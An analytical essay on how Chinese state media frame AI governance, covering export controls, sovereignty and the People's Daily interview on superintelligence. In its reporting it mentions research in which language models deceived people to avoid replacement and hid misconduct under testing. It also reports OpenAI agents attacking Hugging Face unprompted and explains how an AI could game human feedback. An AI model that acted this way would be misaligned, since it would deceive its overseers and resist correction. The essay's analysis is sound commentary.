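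Near the end of the piece, Zhong Sheng accused "some in the United States" of seeing AI as a zero-sum contest and of "politicizing, instrumentalizing, and weaponizing" it through controls on investment, chip exports and cloud computing. The wording does not name Trump or his government, which makes sense a few weeks after a summit. Zhong Sheng added that the world does not want a split into regional AI blocs or an "AI iron curtain", the phrase that headline writers picked up.

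On 14 July Huan Yu Ping used the phrase again, describing it as a view that "all sides" had broadly expressed at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. On 30 September Newsweek published an interview with Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington. According to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner report on the interview, Xie urged Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and to see it as a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation". His use of both phrases, four months after the commentary, very probably comes from Zhong Sheng or from the same guidance, though either phrase alone could be a coincidence.

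Xie had more to point to than Zhong Sheng, because Xi had visited Washington the week before. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a Xinhua report, lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xie spoke of installing "guardrails and brakes" together.

Xie also defended open models by citing a case from July. OpenAI's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without any human telling them to, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help stop them. Xie said facts had proven that "open source and openness do not create insecurity". The case shows that a freely available model can help a defender in a hurry, but it does not rule out that such models also help attackers, a danger that China's own commerce ministry would take seriously within weeks.

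People's Daily Online took a much harsher tone on 25 June in *AI for good* (2026), by Cui Yige. The article begins with the same May summit but turns immediately to American institutions, companies and politicians who "smear" Chinese AI. Cui names Build American AI, a group that had hired a marketing firm to pay influencers to praise American AI and portray China's as a threat, and Anthropic, which had accused Chinese firms of illegally obtaining its data. Zhong Sheng had blamed "some in the United States", but Cui writes that "the U.S." has been "wantonly setting up technological barriers".

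Much of the sharpest material comes from experts Cui interviewed. Li Yan, of a Beijing institute for international relations, argued that Americans who could not easily justify blocking scientific exchange had turned to calling Chinese AI a security threat to rally allies and "encircle" China. Li's remarks appeared on a website and rank well below a Zhong Sheng commentary in authority. In both pieces, however, American controls are the obstacle and China has done nothing to cause them.

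### Sovereignty and its critics

The Initiative's sovereignty clause protects governments from foreign AI. It does much less to protect citizens whose own government uses AI to watch or silence people, because suppliers must obey local law, whatever it requires. The phrase "social order" is also broad enough that it could cover a foreign chatbot that gives frank answers about a ruling party.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, made a related attack at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although he was not discussing the Initiative. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that he warned that "authoritarian regimes" were seeking to use AI for greater control over their citizens, and that a country which partnered with them would be chaining itself to an authoritarian power. He plainly meant China. If Vance is right, a promise to respect the buyer's sovereignty offers little protection,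 because dependence on the supplier undermines that sovereignty.

The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied the next day. In remarks that Global Times carried, he said that China takes AI safety and security seriously and has helped developing countries build capacity. He also objected to dividing countries by ideology, "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing trade and technology. His objection to ideological division echoes the Initiative's clause on equal rights. It responds to Vance's call to avoid certain partners but does not address his charge about control over citizens.

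Guo could have made a better reply by pointing out that the clause also binds Chinese exporters. A Chinese company selling a model in Germany must obey German law and, in the Chinese text, accept its jurisdiction. A government that distrusts Chinese suppliers could hold them to this, but it would have to rely on its own courts and regulators because the Initiative has no means of enforcement.

### China's own export controls

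Guo's complaint about "overstretching" national security became harder to make on 16 October 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. A month earlier, the commerce ministry had attacked an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that urged the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xinhua carried the explanation of the draft controls, and *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) gives further examples from the list.

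| Treatment under the draft | AI examples |
|---|---|
| Banned | Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code; core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data; agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Restricted | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; installing a restricted model on systems abroad |
| Automatic licence | Open-source release; a Chinese firm's own computing centre abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
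| Outside the controls | Use of a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface; technology already public through open source or academic papers |

The ministry's spokesman said that attackers could use some of these technologies against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and that the technologies might fall into the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". He said controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, while the exemptions would encourage openness and most AI technology would remain free to export. The ministry also described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, which Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) repeated. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

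Some of this is consistent with what People's Daily has argued. The Initiative calls on countries to keep AI from terrorists and criminals, and a ban on exporting tools that write malicious code does that. Exempting apps and published models also spares most of the foreign users the paper had in mind in its August articles.

But the defence is very close to the one American officials give. The spokesman called the scope of the AI controls "precise and limited" (精准有限), and "small yard, high fence" means strict control of a limited set of technologies. The draft further weakens the safety argument by also covering large-scale production of polysilicon for solar panels, which nobody could use to attack a power grid. Chinese analysts said more frankly in Global Times that such updates were needed to prevent "the outflow of core technologies", a reason that People's Daily calls monopoly when the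 United States gives it.

The ministry also promised to make exports easier when they are for cooperation among members of the new organisation in Shanghai. Any country can join, but countries that stay out will find some Chinese technology harder to get. This gives China a way to reward membership, which is hard to reconcile with equal rights for all.

The paper's claims are most open to challenge on open models. In July 2026, while People's Daily was praising openness, analysts at Trivium China, a research firm, were discussing reported talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how Chinese companies release their models. According to a thinly sourced report, China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026), the draft could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters.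 Kimi K3 is larger than that but should escape the restriction because it is already public, while a successor would need a licence. If the ministry grants licences as automatically as it has promised, Chinese companies will be able to keep publishing their largest models much as before.

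## What the paper says about AI risk and human control

People's Daily mostly discusses familiar dangers of AI, such as fake content, leaked data, lost jobs and criminal misuse. It also warns that AI could escape human control, though usually in a sentence or two that closely follows Xi. The fullest warning about an AI with its own aims came from a guest in January 2026, but staff articles later that year described AI quite differently.

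### Which risks, and who names them

Peng Fei, a staff commentator, covered everyday risks in People's Daily on 24 July 2026, a week after Xi's speech in Shanghai. Peng praised Chinese plans to assess AI's effect on employment, rules against collecting too much personal data, and approval requirements for internet-connected cars. These come in a passage on *anquan* (safety or security) that first discusses domestic chips, seeds and machine tools, whose supply foreign governments cannot cut off.

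Gu Yekai, who co-wrote the paper's August article on Xi's speech, added bias, fakery and deliberate misuse to the list of risks in People's Daily on 7 September. In the paper's Overseas Edition, the reporter Wang Meihua worried about students who let AI do their thinking. Wang compared this to eating bread that someone else has chewed, which feeds you but builds no muscle.

Two guest writers on the theory pages listed more risks. Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology, wrote on 11 March that the risks had spread from data leaks and discrimination to less visible ones, including deepfakes, "cognitive manipulation" and the infiltration of values. The last is a political fear as much as a technical one. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in People's Daily on 1 December about the risks of models inventing answers, data abuse and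 systems running out of control.

| Risk | Staff writers | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content | Gu | Miao, Zhang, Zeng Yi |
| Privacy and misuse of data | Peng | Miao, Zhang, Zeng Yi |
| Lost jobs | Peng | Miao, who is calmer about it |
| Weaker independent thinking | Wang | None |
| Deliberate misuse | Gu | Zhang |
| Loss of human control | Gu | Zhang, Zeng Yi |
| Manipulation of beliefs and values | None | Miao |
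| Models that deceive the people testing them | None | Zeng Yi |
| Superintelligence with the wrong goals | Peng, in questions only | Zeng Yi |

Miao is calm about AI's effect on jobs because he expects it to take over repetitive work and create new jobs, as earlier technologies did. Cars replaced coachmen with drivers, and shipping containers reduced the number of porters but created demand for people to load containers. Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), which translates the article, doubts the comparison because AI threatens more than dirty and dangerous jobs.

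### The interview on superintelligence

On 9 January 2026, People's Daily published an interview on page 7 headed "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence". Peng Fei interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation who also runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

Peng began with a statement that many scientists and public figures had signed since October 2025, and described it as a call to *postpone* (暂缓) the development of superintelligence. The signatories had asked for a "prohibition" until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Peng's word is defensible, since a ban with conditions for lifting it is a kind of postponement. But it is milder than "prohibition", and Chinese readers would not learn from it that lifting the ban was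 meant to require public support.

Zeng distinguishes artificial general intelligence from superintelligence. Zeng describes the first as a tool that approaches or reaches human ability across many tasks. The second, in Zeng's account, would exceed people in every respect and come close to being a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that humans would struggle to follow or control. Zeng hoped it would be "super-altruistic" but asked what would happen if it were "super-evil". To support this concern, Zeng cited research in which current language models used deception to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they recognised a test.

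Peng then objected that earlier technological revolutions also caused upheaval, but people eventually improved the technology, governed it and benefited from it. Zeng answered that no earlier tool could think independently and outdo its makers, so the damage from superintelligence would not be confined to one area such as jobs, privacy or education. The core risks are loss of control and failed alignment, in which the system's goals do not match human values. A small mismatch that is harmless in a weak system could become catastrophic in a very capable one. Zeng added that the internet is full of records of people behaving badly, and that a superintelligence would inevitably learn from them.

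Zeng said that in the short term, developers can deal with leaks of private data and false information by repeatedly attacking a model, strengthening its defences and evaluating the result. In the long term, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to instil values, would probably fail for superintelligence. In this method, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Zeng did not explain why it would fail. The usual reason given is that people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, so a very capable system could learn to produce answers they approve of without doing what they want.

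Zeng therefore argued that safety has to be the "first principle" of development and that developers must not weaken safeguards to gain performance. Zeng's ideal is a system that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself instead of obeying rules from outside. Zeng also argued that the world needs an international body with the power to act, because making superintelligence safe for everyone will take cooperation, even though building the first one may not. Zeng ended by saying that slowing down slightly (稍稍放慢节奏) would be better than rushing humanity into a danger from which it could not recover.

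The argument about goals is the strongest part, and it does not depend on consciousness, since a system with no inner life could still pursue the wrong objective very effectively. Zeng's claim that superintelligence would become conscious is much more speculative and gives sceptics an easy target. The remedy also conflicts with the official demand for control, because an AI that acts on its own moral intuition might refuse a human order for good reasons, and such a system is hard to call controllable. A slight slowdown is also a modest request from someone who fears an irrecoverable disaster.

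### Whether Zeng speaks for the paper

Zeng's answers are a guest's opinion, but Peng's questions show that a staff writer was willing to treat superintelligence as a real problem and to suggest that other countries were making it worse. Peng called the subject "urgent", said that a loss of control would cross borders, and complained that some developed countries had "the accelerator pressed to the floor" on superintelligence. The interview gives Peng's title as 本报评论员, which is also the byline on the paper's authoritative unsigned articles, but with a personal name attached it only identifies Peng's job.

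China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published on 12 February, gave English readers a softer version of the interview. The state-run newspaper ran excerpts without Peng's questions and left out the research on deceptive models and the sentence naming misalignment and loss of control as the core risks. Zeng had said that developed countries with advanced technology bore a special duty to prevent reckless development. The English version changed this to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China. The editors also noted that the views were not necessarily China Daily's own. Newspapers put such disclaimers on all sorts of opinion pieces, so this one is little evidence of whether officials disliked the interview, but it does show that the editors were not presenting Zeng's views as policy.

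Later articles are better evidence. Peng did not mention superintelligence when writing about AI in July without a guest. In June, Yang Jianlei argued nearly the opposite of Zeng's case in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, another Party journal. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays by three scholars, Yang described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or moral responsibility, and counted panic about machines replacing humans among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang was also an invited contributor. Party editors evidently allow scholars to disagree about this, which would be unlikely if the leadership had settled on an answer.

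### The thousand-li horse

In July, Xi gave the papers a different image for AI, a 千里马, the legendary horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day. He said it should run "both fast and steadily", and in the same sentence repeated the older demand that AI be safe, reliable and controllable, so the horse became the popular version of the "safe and controllable" formula.

The state news agency Xinhua used the line as a headline on the evening of the speech. On 19 July, a commentator on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, wrote that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless. Xinhua wrote the same day that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting it in shackles. People's Daily printed articles with the horse in their headlines on 6 and 18 August.

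Gu's article of 7 September gives the paper's fullest explanation of the image. A horse does not choose its own direction, Gu wrote, and AI "has no autonomous consciousness", so whether it creates value or risk depends on who uses it, how and for what. Gu wrote that without reins, the horse could very likely become a "wild horse" beyond human command. Seven weeks earlier, Xinhua had published almost the same sentence with "may" (可能) instead of "very likely" (很可能). The one-character difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, although the paper's writers are known for arguing over single words.

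The horse comparison fits poorly with what Zeng told the paper in January. Zeng said that superintelligence could not be treated as a tool, whereas Xi called AI a "trusted tool" and Gu attributed the danger to its users. The image also doesn't fully support Gu's explanation, since a horse that bolts is a problem even when its rider means well. Gu also said that the technology is moving from "passive training" to "autonomous evolution", which makes it harder to argue that everything depends on the user.

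They differ on timing as well. Zeng wanted governments to stop reacting to each new development and prepare in advance. Gu wrote that wherever the horse runs, regulation should follow. But in the same article, Gu also called for measures against loss of control to keep pace with the technology, and warned against both neglecting oversight and overdoing it.

On 11 September People's Daily ran another discussion of AI in the column that had hosted Zeng. It paired its commentator Li Zheng with Zhu Minwu, a commentator at Shanghai's Jiefang Daily, under a headline about using good governance to guide AI towards good. Li opened with the standard statement that AI brings huge opportunities and also challenges for governance, a much gentler start than Peng's question about why so many scientists wanted to postpone superintelligence.

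### Tests and drills, but no pause

The most detailed list of measures is in Zhang's article of 1 December, whose title calls for a "safe and controllable" system of AI development. Zhang wants safety requirements to apply from the collection of data to the retirement of a model. The practical proposals are:

- **High-risk systems:** close monitoring, records that auditors can check, and a human who can step in when the system fails.
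- **Before release:** safety evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, plus legal conditions for entering the market.
- **Law:** grades of risk, clearer rules on liability, and a "negative list" of forbidden uses or practices.
- **Emergencies:** regular consultation between agencies, joint supervision and drills.
- **Other countries:** cooperation on testing and standards, and shared information about risks, provided that it protects China's national security and development interests.

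Low-risk uses would face lighter rules. Zhang also wants safety built into products from the start and calls for "active defence" instead of passive response. Zeng uses a similar expression, but the phrase is common in cybersecurity, so Zhang may not have had the interview in mind.

Miao's proposals from March are more specific about what companies should do. Companies would test new products in regulatory sandboxes, where officials relax some rules for a limited trial. Firms working on self-driving cars, medicine and finance would hold regular drills for poisoned models, deepfakes and inputs designed to fool a system.

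Some of these measures already exist. Gu lists laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, the interim rules on generative AI, and newer guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Zhang's human backstop and entry rules could stop a particular dangerous product. But neither Zhang nor Miao sets a level of capability at which a developer would have to stop, and neither proposes a pause. Zhang's grades of risk come closest, but Zhang does not say where the boundaries between grades should be or who would set them. Even Zeng, who wanted to go slower, suggested no test for when it would be safe to speed up again.

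### Agents as a shared danger

By the spring of 2026 the Overseas Edition was covering AI agents as a separate problem. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *Global AI Governance* (2026), available in English from Fudan University since 25 March, cites an experiment in which researchers from Harvard, MIT and other institutions let agents operate freely in simulated companies and recorded 11 serious security incidents in two weeks. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan asked who is responsible when someone hands authority to an agent and it goes wrong. Zhou Yajin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong pointed out that early AI laws mostly hold the model provider responsible, but an agent may also depend on toolmakers, app developers and cloud services.

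Li Yan called this a challenge common to all countries, and Jiang said that a regulatory gap in one country "may become a global risk source". None of the experts presented it as an American failing, including Li, whose remarks about American "encirclement" appeared on People's Daily Online that June.

That was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so it doesn't show how the paper regards that incident. Gu's September article and Zhang's December article both discuss loss of control, but neither mentions the attack or any American company, even though the attack offered an easy chance to blame American developers. Both articles therefore present loss of control as a general possibility, without the year's best-known example of agents acting against their developer's wishes.

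### How outsiders judge Beijing's concern

Foreign specialists already disagreed in 2025 over whether Xi's talk of "unprecedented" risks meant new regulation or only more emphasis on an existing position. Some developments since then lend some support to Scott Singer, who expected regulation. According to Xinhua, the amended Cybersecurity Law now covers AI, and Xi has told an international audience that AI must always remain under human control. Like Zeng, other senior Chinese scientists have raised the alarm. In April 2026, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met Western colleagues in London and signed a joint statement on AI-driven attacks. According to Tsinghua's report of the meeting, they warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, and asked governments to work together against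 this and against biological misuse. The signatories were not speaking for the Chinese government, but its officials are almost certainly aware of their views.

The sceptical case is stronger on superintelligence. The Initiative already called for human control in 2023, so Xi's repetition of the demand in 2026 is weak evidence of new alarm. "Safe and controllable" can also refer to politically acceptable answers, protected data or chips that Washington cannot withhold. A government could pursue all of these energetically without believing that an AI might one day resist its makers. Tracking People's Daily considers Miao's article an important guide to elite thinking, and thinks Miao mainly wants AI to strengthen Chinese industry. Miao discusses risk in the final part of the article.

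Beijing's concern about misuse is easier to believe because it has started to write rules against misuse. October's draft export controls would limit hacking tools, which pose dangers similar to those that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin described in London.
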